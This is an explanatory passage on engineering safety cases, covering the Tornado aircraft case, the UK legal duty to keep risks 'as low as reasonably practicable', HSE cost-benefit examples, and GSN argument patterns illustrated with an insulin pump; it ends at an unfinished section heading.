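Dividing the claim by component suits a product that several companies build, because each can argue for its own part. But if the controller sends doses in tenths of a unit and the motor's electronics read them as whole units, each component meets its own specification and the wearer still gets ten times the dose.

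Dividing the claim by life-cycle stage draws attention to work that designers may forget, such as repair and disposal. A repairer might fit a new motor without updating the software that controls it. But the same hazard, too much insulin, can result from a design error, a manufacturing defect or a bad repair. Each stage may have its own small allowance for this risk, with no goal covering the total.

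Requirements are easier to test than a general claim of safety, and regulators often supply them. But meeting them does not guarantee safety, since an alarm can be as loud as required and still fail to wake someone who has taken out a hearing aid.

Authors can combine these approaches to catch problems that one alone would miss. In Kelly's example, the top claim is that a press's control software is free of faults. One strategy is to argue that the software meets all its safety requirements, and a second is to argue that it is free of all the identified software hazards. To support the second, he cites a fault tree and test results for a particular hazard, the press closing unintentionally after the point of no return. The hazard analysis might reveal a missing requirement. The combination gives less protection if the same people listed both the requirements and the hazards from the same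 understanding of the machine.

### The Tornado safety case

The Tornado was a combat aircraft that Britain, Germany and Italy developed together. The Ministry of Defence (2015) released the aircraft's British safety case after a freedom of information request, and warned that the document was over ten years old and did not reflect the safety argument the ministry was using by then.

The Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) explains that the designers had obtained clearance for the aircraft by following set procedures, under contracts that did not require a safety case. The project team therefore reconstructed an argument from existing processes and records. This resembles a bottom-up method that the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes for projects with plenty of evidence but no argument. The author asks what each item of evidence shows, combines the answers into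 higher claims, and then works back down to check whether the lower claims are sufficient to support them. The danger is that the author ends up with the claims the records happen to support.

The top of the goal structure in the Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004) reads as follows, in shortened wording:

```
Goal 0: Tornado operations are acceptably safe.
  Strategy: Argue by effective management systems
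    Goal 1: The aircraft and its support equipment are under
            effective control.
    Goal 2: Management arrangements ensure safe use.
    Goal 3: Management arrangements keep interactions with other
            systems and the environment safe.
    Goal 4: In-service experience confirms acceptable safety.
    Goal 5: The three-nation support arrangements meet UK needs.
    Goal 6: Safety management systems keep all risks ALARP.
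```

None of these goals names a hazard. Hazards appear lower down, where the authors sort them largely by life-cycle stage. Goals 1161 to 1165 cover hazards from the original design, production, configuration changes, operating requirements and support. Each is a claim that people have identified, documented and communicated the hazards of that stage. All five could be true of an aircraft with a risk that is fully documented but still intolerable. Goal 64 is a claim that the project manages and mitigates hazards appropriately, but it also covers only hazards in general.

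The person who made the freedom of information request had asked about mid-air collision, and complained that the two-page extract the Ministry first supplied did not cover it. In the full case, the nearest goal is probably Goal 311, which claims effective management of "air traffic risks". No goal has mid-air collision in its title, so a reader cannot start from that hazard and follow its causes, measures and residual risk down to the evidence, as they can for too much insulin in the pump example.

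This is mostly what Kelly calls a process argument, which infers safety from how people designed and managed the system. He reports that engineers typically consider such arguments weaker than arguments about the product, though useful alongside them. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a later manual on air system safety cases, lists "Hazards Managed" and an effective safety management system among five main facets of a case.

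The Tornado report has no settled definition of "acceptably safe" either. The context attached to Goal 0 records that the project's safety targets were still under review. The Tornado's safety panel had set an interim maximum of 2 × 10⁻⁵ losses per flying hour from technical causes, or one aircraft every 50,000 hours. The RAF's Tornados had flown about 1.2 million hours, over which that rate would permit 24 losses. The report does not divide the limit among hazards, so readers cannot add up the hazards and compare the total with it, as they can for the pump. The limit also excludes losses from other causes, for which the panel planned a separate target.

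The Ministry of Defence's *Summary of ongoing developmental areas* (2004) has 92 entries on work still to be done across the main case and a supporting one. Several concern whether the hazard list was complete. The team still had to confirm that it had captured the hazards from production and from configuration changes, develop a contractor hazard log, and document how the organisations involved would exchange hazard information. The diagram also contains a note to check for operational hazards that nobody had communicated to the project team. The case covered only peacetime flying and left combat hazards for later development.

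The report nevertheless concludes that there was a "valid safety case" for continuing to fly the aircraft. Its reasons are that safety management followed British regulations and procedures, and that the aircraft had a good record in service. The first reason supports a claim about management. To conclude from it that the aircraft was safe, one would also need the hazard argument, which the team had not finished.

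The service record is better evidence because it reflects all hazards, including unlisted ones. A hazard that destroyed one aircraft per 100,000 flying hours would have caused about 12 losses in 1.2 million hours, and investigators would very likely have noticed. A hazard a hundred times rarer would probably have caused none. The record also came from a younger fleet, so it was a less reliable guide to the safety of older aircraft. The Ministry was extending the Tornado's life beyond the 4,000 flying hours originally required, so the designers had to reassess the aircraft for that greater age.

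## What "as low as reasonably practicable" requires

Goal 6 of the Tornado safety case claims that management systems keep all risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A British safety case needs such a claim because keeping risks this low is a legal duty. The meaning of that duty comes from a dispute about a coal mine.

### The test in Edwards v National Coal Board

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight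 the cost should have.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) still treats Edwards as the key case and says that the courts have offered little other guidance. It reads "gross" as a deliberate bias towards safety, because a measure is still compulsory if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million is obviously grossly disproportionate if it spares five workers bruised knees, but obviously proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

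A duty holder's ability to pay does not affect which measures are reasonably practicable. A company close to bankruptcy must take the same measures as a rich competitor with the same plant, because HSE wants a level playing field.

### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places a general duty on every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a similar duty towards other people whom its work may affect. HSE applies the same tests to this phrase as to ALARP, though prosecutors have to use the wording in the relevant statute.

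Failing to meet the duty is a crime, even if nobody is hurt. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the section on non-employees means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger.

Section 40 of the Act puts the burden of proof on the accused, who must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Suppose a prosecutor shows that the drive belts of the Whatford press exposed operators to a risk, and suggests a brake that would have stopped the belts at once. The company must then prove that the brake's price was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

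Rushton and Finch (2018) suggest in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that, on a strict reading of Asquith's judgment, only a defence prepared before the accident will help. The COMAH regulations for major chemical sites require operators to demonstrate to the regulator that they have taken all necessary measures. Rushton and Finch describe this as asking companies to "get their defence in first".

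The European Commission thought the British duty was too weak. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning practicability. It let countries make exceptions only for events that were unforeseeable or that no amount of care could have prevented. The Commission argued that employers were responsible for any other harmful event at work. It also argued that weighing costs conflicted with the directive's preamble, which says safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. Britain replied that the directive required a safe workplace rather than a risk-free one, and left each country to decide who was liable after an accident.

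In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice held that the directive did not require no-fault liability, which would make employers answerable for accidents even when they had done nothing wrong. The Commission had also conceded that employers need not remove every risk, and it had not explained clearly what the duty then required apart from liability. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had the burden of proving an infringement and had not met it, but the court did not rule that the British test satisfies European law.

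### The three bands of risk

The Edwards test compares a measure with a risk, but it sets no upper limit on the risk itself. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) addresses this by dividing risks into three bands, based on one person's chance of being killed by the activity in a year.

| Band | Annual risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must change or stop, except in exceptional circumstances. |
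| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP and the duty holder reviews it periodically. |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains. |

HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers. Most hazardous industries are therefore in the middle band, where a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

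Individual risk can be low even when a single accident could kill hundreds of people. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The criterion came from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

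The bands are HSE policy and do not appear in the 1974 Act. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, stresses that the law does not mention "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable" risks and does not require anyone to quantify a risk.

Who should set the limits is now a political question. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group commissioned by the prime minister, wrote in its interim report that many stakeholders wanted ALARP re-evaluated, particularly how duty holders and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable". It said the current interpretation was making people averse to risk and reluctant to challenge or debate. Its final report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define tolerable risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects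 consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). But Wangmo reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) that some of the promised clarifications, including risk definitions, were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

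### Why good practice comes before calculation

In most cases the inspector compares what the company does with *relevant good practice*, without anyone doing a calculation. Relevant good practice means established precautions that HSE accepts as keeping that kind of risk as low as reasonably practicable. The most authoritative sources are prescriptive laws, approved codes of practice and government guidance, followed by technical standards and guidance agreed within an industry.

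The assessment starts with good practice because the people who established it have already considered the risk, the cost and the technical difficulty. A company that follows it does not need to repeat that work, although its legal duty is unchanged. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the company must fit one even if the machine runs for only ten minutes, and cannot argue that such a short exposure makes the risk too small to justify the guard.

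A company cannot use a cost calculation to avoid good practice unless it shows unequivocally that its alternative is at least as effective. But a habit shared by a whole industry may not be good practice, and new technology can make an old standard inadequate. Wangmo reports that the Office for Nuclear Regulation emphasises in its latest policy that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

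An ALARP demonstration can therefore be short. If good practice covers an activity completely, Rushton and Finch think the company need only say so and state that it follows that practice. Otherwise the company must close any gaps, look for further measures, and either adopt each one or justify rejecting it. Industries with safety case regimes are those where accidents could be worst, and HSE notes that good practice is particularly likely to be incomplete in them.

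### Calculating the cost of preventing an explosion

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how to compare costs and benefits when good practice does not settle the matter. Its example considers how much a company should be prepared to spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant with 25 years of life left. Analysts estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340.

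HSE multiplies the number of casualties by a value for each, by the annual frequency and by 25 years:

| Harm | People | Value per person (2003) | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

The total looks small because the chance of the explosion happening in the plant's remaining life is only about 1 in 4,000. If it did happen, the casualties would amount to about £37 million by these values.

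The value of a prevented death is a price for reducing small risks to many people. If a measure lowers the annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death a year on average. At £1,336,800 per prevented death, that reduction is worth about £13 per person. HSE distinguishes this from the value that society or a court might put on a particular person's life.

The last step is to multiply the safety benefit by the *disproportion factor*. The company may refuse a measure only if it costs more than the result. For an explosion this serious, HSE thinks the factor is unlikely to be above 10, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000, ten times the benefit. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

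There is no formula for the factor. HSE reports a rule of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The result also depends on what counts as a cost. The company may include installation, training, maintenance and production lost during a shutdown, but oil that can be pumped later is only delayed income. The company must also subtract any savings. If the explosion would destroy £40 million of equipment, preventing it saves an expected £10,000. The company deducts this saving from the cost of the measure and does not multiply it by 10, because it isn't a safety benefit.

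Now suppose that an automatic shut-off system would eliminate the risk for £150,000 after savings. On the analysts' estimate of how likely explosions are, the cost is 16 times the benefit, and the company could apparently refuse. If explosions are three times as likely, the benefit rises to about £27,800, the ratio falls to 5.4 and the company must buy the system. HSE says that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. So unless the company has already used the most pessimistic values, a ratio that is above the disproportion factor but less than three times it is not compelling evidence that a measure is unreasonable.

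A calculation of this kind cannot be a company's whole ALARP argument. Nor can it justify an intolerable risk or obviously poor engineering.

### How ALARP differs from similar tests

A fixed risk limit is met once the risk is below it. The insulin pump met its limit of one death per million pump-years, but an ALARP duty would still require a cheap alarm if it would halve the remaining risk.

US radiation rules set maximum doses and also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty similar to ALARP. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to drop this duty and keep the dose limits, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation safety practice* (2026). The proposal would also add specific precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits.

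The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the change in Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026). He imagines a road with a 55 mph limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, which drivers, police officers and courts would all interpret differently. The analogy is fair where no good practice exists, but where it does, an operator has much more definite guidance. The commission expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, warns that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases.

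Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives cost and benefit equal weight, a disproportion factor of 1. Suppose the chemical company can halve the explosion risk for £4,000 or eliminate it for £40,000. Ordinary analysis justifies the cheaper measure, which brings a benefit of about £4,600, but not the other, which costs more than four times its benefit. With a factor of 10, both are reasonably practicable. HSE then expects the company to choose the £40,000 measure because it leaves the lowest residual risk.

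A rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing one can be too lenient, because a safety measure often costs much less to include in a new plant than to add to an old one. Two similar plants can both have risks that are ALARP even though the older one is more dangerous. An operator who built a new plant only as safe as the old one could therefore break the law.

The rule can also be stricter than ALARP. HSE allows a duty holder to relax a precaution when circumstances change, provided the risk remains ALARP. For example, a factory that stops using a toxic solvent may no longer need all its ventilation.

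### The objection that predictions are guesswork

The explosion calculation depends on the figure of 1 in 100,000 per year, and Miller argues that nobody can know such a figure. Reliable statistics need a large and representative sample. Road accidents provide one, but major industrial accidents are too rare and the plants too different. Analysts therefore use data on more common events, such as small leaks, which have different causes from the large leaks that lead to disasters. They also multiply probabilities as if the failures were independent. Because the accident is so rare, experience is unlikely to reveal an error in the estimate.

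According to Miller, a controlled study sponsored by HSE found that different consultants' risk predictions varied by a factor of 10,000. If the explosion frequency could be up to 100 times lower or higher than estimated, the most the company should spend would range from about £930 to £9.3 million.

Miller's main example is the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, in which 31 people died after a train passed a signal at danger. The rail industry had earlier rejected an automatic protection system that should have prevented the crash, partly because an analysis put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. The public inquiry accepted the analysis. Miller thinks the ratio was meaningless because the possible error was so much larger, and he also doubts that 3.1 counts as "gross" disproportion. He calculates that the system would have paid for itself by saving four lives. That point is weaker, since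 an unlikely accident can follow a sound estimate, and Miller concedes that the timing could have been chance.

One reply is that these estimates are the best available. Miller accepts this for business decisions but not as legal proof, though he notes that no court has tested the probabilistic part of an ALARP case for a major accident. HSE's approach suggests a better reply. Companies can settle most cases by following good practice, without a prediction; a calculation is never the whole argument; and the company must vary the doubtful inputs to see whether the answer changes. This works well when the uncertainty is a factor of three, but when it is a factor of 10,000, the company will usually learn only that the calculation can't settle the question, which is still useful to know.

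Miller would replace the prediction with what he calls a well-reasoned argument, in which engineers work through each foreseeable way an accident could happen and show which barriers prevent it. He cites the explosion at Esso's Longford plant in Australia, where operators restarted a pump and the temperature difference fractured a heat exchanger. Engineers would have learned little about that sequence from an average rate of human error, but a review of the procedure might have led them to add an alarm or an automatic shutdown. Such fixes are often cheap enough that nobody needs to calculate whether they are worthwhile.

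Refusing an expensive measure is harder to justify. Miller says that unreasonable proposals are obvious, such as burying a nuclear power station deep underground, but the £150,000 shut-off system is not clearly reasonable or unreasonable. His method would let the company leave out an accident that required several unlikely and independent failures at once, on the ground that it was not reasonably foreseeable. Deciding what is reasonably foreseeable is still a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

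## Turning ALARP into steps of an argument

After a company decides which safety measures to adopt, it must present its reasoning so that a regulator can check it. Kelly wrote a GSN pattern for this in February 1997, and *Safety Case Patterns* includes it as a worked example. The Safety Critical Systems Club, an association for people who work in system safety, still lists the pattern in an online catalogue, but warns that some of the catalogue needs updating to the latest GSN standard.

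### Kelly's pattern

The pattern sorts hazards by their level of risk and makes a separate argument for each level. In slightly simplified wording:

```
Goal G1: The treatment of system hazards follows the ALARP
         principle.
  in context of
    Context C1: List of identified hazards and their risks
  supported by
    Goal G2: The system has no intolerable risks.
      in context of
        Context C2: Definition of "intolerable"
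      supported by
        Solution Sn1: Hazard log     [if it never contained any]
      or, for each hazard X that was intolerable, by
        Goal G5: The designers have dealt with the risk from X.
          supported by one of
            Goal G6: X can no longer occur.
            Goal G7: The risk from X is now tolerable.
                     [G8 must then hold as well]
            Goal G9: The risk from X is negligible.
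    Goal G3: All tolerable risks are as low as reasonably
             practicable.
      in context of
        Context C3: Definition of "tolerable"
      supported by, for each tolerable hazard X,
        Goal G8: The risk from X is as low as reasonably
                 practicable.
          supported by
            Goal G10: X is necessarily present, because of some
                      benefit.
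            Goal G11: The designers have taken measures to reduce
                      the risk from X.
            Goal G12: Reducing the risk from X further requires
                      disproportionate expense.
              in context of
                Context C5: Definition of "disproportionate"
    Goal G4: The risk from each remaining hazard is negligible.
      in context of
        Context C4: Definition of "negligible"
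      supported by, for each remaining hazard X,
        Goal G9: The risk from X is negligible.
```

The three definitions of risk levels must leave no gaps, or a hazard could fall outside all three branches. They must also suit single hazards, whereas HSE's bands apply to one person's total annual risk from an activity. Each of the insulin pump's four hazards may cause 0.25 deaths per million pump-years. If the maker applied HSE's one-in-a-million line to each hazard, all four would count as negligible and the ALARP branch would be empty. A machine with 40 such hazards would pass in the same way, although its total risk of 10 in a million is in HSE's middle band.

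The maker therefore needs lower thresholds for individual hazards. Suppose it calls a hazard intolerable above 0.25 deaths per million pump-years and negligible below 0.01. The hazard of delivering too much insulin, at 0.25, then falls in the middle band and needs the full argument.

G2 has to be a separate claim because a risk can be ALARP and still be unacceptable, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) points out in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025). The guide adds that a risk can be broadly acceptable before anyone has shown it to be ALARP, which exposes a gap in G4. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, assumed that for risks in the lowest band, a chemical site following good practice need only consider obvious and cheap further measures. The legal duty still applies in that band, so an author should add a short claim under G4 that the maker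 follows good practice and has not overlooked any cheap measure.

C5 also needs care, because Kelly describes it as a definition of cost-effectiveness, whereas a British company may refuse a measure only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate.

### The premises of the middle claim

G11 claims that the designers did something, and G12 claims that doing more would cost too much. Neither shows that the designers knew what else they could have done. ONR boils the duty down to two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it do it? An ALARP claim for a hazard in the middle band therefore needs three premises:

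1. The search for further measures was adequate, so the list of options includes every measure that might be reasonably practicable.
2. The company has adopted relevant good practice, or something at least as effective.
3. Each measure that the company rejected fails the gross-disproportion test.

The second premise is separate because a company can't use a cost calculation to reject good practice.

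**The search.** The maker needs a record of the options it considered. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* acknowledges that there is no general duty to keep one, but finds it difficult to see how a company could demonstrate ALARP without referring to the options it discarded. It recommends starting with the safest option and moving to the next safest only if the first is not reasonably practicable. (HSE's guidance for inspectors dates from 2001 to 2003, and HSE (2025) is reviewing it.)

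For a pump motor that keeps running, the safest option might be a motor too weak to deliver a fatal dose. The next options might be a smaller insulin reservoir, a second cut-off circuit, an alarm, and an emergency injection that raises blood sugar, in that order. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written for the offshore industry, uses a similar order of preference, with elimination first and rescue last. Evidence that the search for options was adequate could include minutes of design meetings, incident reports from other pumps, and a review by engineers from outside the project.

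None of this proves that the list of measures is complete. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major hazards, gives a practical stopping rule: the risk is ALARP if neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify another measure that looks reasonable. The rule works only if some of them know a lot about the system.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) accepts that good practice alone may be enough. The pump maker's evidence could be a table that matches each clause of the current pump standards to a test result or design document. The maker would also have to show that the standards fit home use, because a standard for hospital pumps might rely on a nurse to hear an alarm that is too quiet to wake the wearer.

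To show gross disproportion, the maker needs to compare the cost and benefit of each measure it rejected. Suppose it expects to sell 500,000 pumps that each last four years, a total of 2 million pump-years. At 0.10 deaths per million pump-years, motors that keep running would kill 0.2 people on average. At HSE's 2003 value for a prevented death, eliminating this risk is worth about £267,000. If a second cut-off circuit eliminated it for £3 per pump, the total cost would be £1.5 million, or 5.6 times the benefit.

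HSE starts from a disproportion factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for those close to unacceptable. The maker could refuse the circuit at a factor of 2 but would have to fit it at 10. The maker should therefore justify the factor in C5 before it knows which answer it prefers.

### From each hazard to the whole system

Many safety cases repeat these steps for each hazard and conclude that the system as a whole is ALARP. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) reports this inference in real cases from several industries, typically with no justification. The inference is valid only if ALARP distributes over hazards, meaning that a system is ALARP whenever the risk from each of its hazards is.

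Menon and colleagues define ALARP by comparing the whole design with its alternatives. Their formula uses a negative constant because risk falls as cost rises, but the idea is easier to follow with positive quantities. Let *C*₀ be the cost of the chosen design, and *R*₀ the harm expected from all its hazards over its life, valued in pounds. Let *C*₁ and *R*₁ be the same quantities for an alternative, and *D* the disproportion factor. The chosen design is ALARP if no alternative has *R*₁ < *R*₀ and

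*C*₁ − *C*₀ ≤ *D* × (*R*₀ − *R*₁)

In other words, there must be no safer design whose extra cost is at most *D* times its extra benefit. A safer design that costs less always rules out the chosen one, because the left side is then negative. When risk is measured in pounds, a factor of 10 corresponds to a constant of −0.1 in the original formula.

The definition uses total risk, so claims about single hazards are not enough to establish ALARP. Menon and colleagues list six circumstances in which the inference from single hazards to total risk fails. The first three examples below use the pump, and the others are based on their examples.

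| Circumstance | Example |
|---|---|
| The hazard list is incomplete. | Nobody listed the danger that the tube might strangle a toddler. |
| Hazards overlap, so the analysis counts a risk twice. | A pump delivers a whole night's insulin at once and then runs dry, and both dose hazards include the resulting death. |
| Systems depend on each other or fail from a common cause. | One voltage surge destroys the motor controller and the cut-off circuit. |
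| A measure against one risk increases another. | A measure against fire on a submarine makes drowning more likely. |
| Several hazards or systems share the cost of a measure. | A software analysis tool is too expensive for one system but worthwhile for several. |
| Several hazards draw on the same limited resource. | An operator could handle any one emergency, but not several at once. |

A shared cost can defeat the inference even if the hazards are independent, the list is complete and every figure is right. Suppose a company making a small run of pumps could replace the tube, battery compartment and controller with a single sealed unit for £300,000. The redesign would bring £10,000 of safety benefit on each of the four hazards. With a disproportion factor of 10, the calculation is:

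| Test | Benefit | Most the company must spend | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hazard separately | £10,000 | £100,000 | £300,000 | Refuse |
| The whole pump | £40,000 | £400,000 | £300,000 | Redesign |

If four teams each dealt with one hazard, all four would reject the redesign. G12 would appear true in every branch, but the pump would not be ALARP.

The two tests disagree when the cost is more than *D* times the largest benefit on any one hazard but no more than *D* times the sum of the benefits. In this example, that means any cost above £100,000 and up to £400,000. The result also depends on how the author divides up the hazards. A company could justify refusing more measures by splitting "too much insulin" into three hazards, one for each cause, because each would then have a smaller benefit to set against the same cost.

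If each team counted the full £40,000, G12 would be false in all four branches and the inference would survive the example. HSE expects a company to count every benefit of a measure, including reductions in risks other than the one it was meant for. But G12 mentions only the risk from hazard X, which encourages a team to count only the benefit on X. To count the rest, the team would need to know how the redesign affects the other three hazards, and working that out is already an analysis of the whole system.

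Looking only at the whole system can also be a mistake. HSE wants companies to consider the whole system, but also to check whether a measure that costs too much everywhere would be reasonable in particular places or, by the same logic, for particular groups of people. Suppose coated tubes would prevent all fatal infections and cost £30 per pump. At 0.25 deaths per million pump-years, infection would kill 0.5 people over 2 million pump-years, so preventing it is worth about £668,000. Coated tubes for all 500,000 pumps would cost £15 million, 22 times the benefit. But if all the deaths occur among the 1% of wearers with weak immune systems, supplying only those wearers would cost £150,000, less than a quarter of the benefit.

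### Moving risk to other people

A measure may protect one group by exposing another. For example, a ventilation system may protect workers from fumes by blowing the fumes towards the neighbours. If the new risk comes from the same hazard, as it does here, HSE expects the company to subtract it from the benefit of the measure.

If the new risk comes from a different hazard, the company must also reduce that risk until it is ALARP. For example, scaffold fans protect passers-by from falling objects, but scaffolders could fall while erecting them. The company should install the fans and make the scaffolders' work as safe as reasonably practicable. It should leave the fans out only if, with both risks properly controlled, the risk to scaffolders is still greater than the risk to passers-by that the fans would prevent.

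Analysts can easily overlook the people whom a safety measure puts at new risk. In an example from Oil & Gas UK, adding a subsea isolation valve to an existing oil pipeline may protect the crew on the platform but endangers the divers who install it.

Conversely, a system can be ALARP even when one of its parts is not. Menon and colleagues consider a military force that makes its training more realistic, which reduces the risk in operations but makes the training more dangerous. The force could make training safer by holding it only in daylight, so the training risk is not ALARP on its own. The combined risk to personnel might still be ALARP.

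Buyers of complex military systems reportedly often require a separate ALARP claim for each subsystem. If the people responsible for training and operations can't see each other's risks, each group may increase the other's without knowing it, so the separate claims don't guarantee that the overall risk will be ALARP.

Even a correct total does not show who bears the risk. Suppose a pump injures eight wearers and four carers a year. One redesign would prevent two injuries in each group, leaving six among wearers and two among carers. Another, at the same cost, would prevent four injuries to wearers, leaving four in each group. Both leave eight injuries. Menon and colleagues call the first approach "fairness in improvement" and the second "fairness in outcome". The ALARP test does not determine which to choose, so the company should explain its choice in the safety case.

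### Moving risk over time

A temporary increase in risk can be worthwhile if it makes the system safer later. Suppose the maker must disable the pump's cut-off circuit for a week to update its software, which raises a wearer's risk of death from 1 to 20 in a million per year. The week adds about 0.4 in a million to the wearer's risk. If the update then lowers the annual risk from 1 to 0.8 in a million for four years, it removes 0.8 in a million in total. The wearer is better off, although an assessment of that week alone would put the risk at 20 times the pump's limit.

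ONR accepts that risk may have to rise during essential work such as maintenance or decommissioning, but it does not generally accept that a short duration is enough to justify the increase. The pump maker would still have to look for ways to make the week safer, such as lending wearers a spare pump.

A measure also brings less benefit if the system will soon be retired. ONR may accept this as a reason not to improve an old plant if the plant's closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away, and the risk remains below its limits. ONR usually rejects the argument that decommissioning should wait because future costs count for less today.

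Oil & Gas UK warns against a misuse of this reasoning that it calls "reverse ALARP". A company argues that repairing a broken safety device would cost too much because the plant has only a few years left. Oil & Gas UK rejects this argument, since good practice requires the company to restore a device it once installed. The company may leave the device out of use if the original reason for it no longer applies.

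### Repairing the argument

To repair the argument, the author should make the ALARP claim about the whole system and argue over measures rather than hazards. For the pump, it might look like this:

```
Goal R1: The pump's total risk is as low as reasonably
         practicable.
  in context of
    Context K1: Everyone exposed to the pump, from manufacture
                to disposal
    Context K2: Disproportion factor, values for harm, and the
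                baseline for comparing options
  supported by
    Goal R2: The risk assessment covers all hazards and their
             interactions.
    Goal R3: No group's risk exceeds its limit.
    Goal R4: The pump follows all relevant good practice.
    Goal R5: The options list includes every measure that might
             be reasonably practicable.
    Goal R6: Each rejected option is grossly disproportionate.
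      supported by
        Strategy S1: Argument over each rejected option and
                     relevant combination
          supported by
            Goal R7: The cost of {Option Y} is grossly
                     disproportionate to its total benefit.
              supported by
                Solution Sn1: Costs and benefits across all
                              hazards, groups and years
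    Goal R8: New risks from the adopted measures are as low as
             reasonably practicable.
```

The arguments about single hazards are still useful under R2, and engineers can still look for measures one hazard at a time. Each measure they find goes on a common list, and somebody adds up its effects across the whole pump. The £300,000 redesign appears on the list once, with a benefit of £40,000.

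R4 may give less support than it appears to because, as HSE points out, good-practice documents may not foresee a particular combination of hazards. R2 also needs somebody to examine the finished design as a whole. HSE warns that joining separate systems may create further risk, although it may also create new opportunities to reduce risk.

R6 has to cover combinations of measures. Twenty measures can be combined in more than a million ways, but the maker can ignore most of them. If costs and benefits add up, and every measure costs more than *D* times its benefit, any combination of those measures does too. The maker has to examine only combinations in which measures share a cost or change each other's effects.

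For example, suppose recalling the pumps costs £2 million, and the maker could fit either or both of two new parts during the recall. Each part costs another £200,000 and brings £150,000 of benefit. With a factor of 10, one part alone justifies spending up to £1.5 million, but fitting it costs £2.2 million with the recall. Both parts together justify spending up to £3 million and cost £2.4 million, so the maker must fit both.

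The choice of baseline in K2 can also decide the result. Suppose the factor is 10 and the maker could deal with a motor that keeps running in two ways. An alarm would prevent 80% of the deaths for £250,000, and a weaker motor would prevent all of them for £2 million. Measured against the existing pump, the weaker motor costs 7.5 times its £267,000 benefit, which is below the factor of 10. HSE measures each option from the present situation and expects the maker to choose the one with the lowest residual risk, so the maker should fit the weaker motor.

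Under the formula from Menon and colleagues, the maker could choose the alarm, because moving from the alarm to the weaker motor costs another £1.75 million, about 33 times the further benefit of roughly £53,000. HSE's method prevents a company from using a cheap measure to make a better one look unreasonable, while the formula means a company doesn't have to spend a large sum on a small remaining risk.

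Oil & Gas UK calls this problem "option dependence". It suggests also considering how certain each risk reduction is and whether the measure eliminates the hazard or only limits the harm. The maker should compare the two options before fitting either, because if it installs the alarm this year and doesn't consider the weaker motor until next year, the "present situation" will already include the alarm, and even HSE's method will make the motor look too expensive.

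## How much confidence a structured argument can earn

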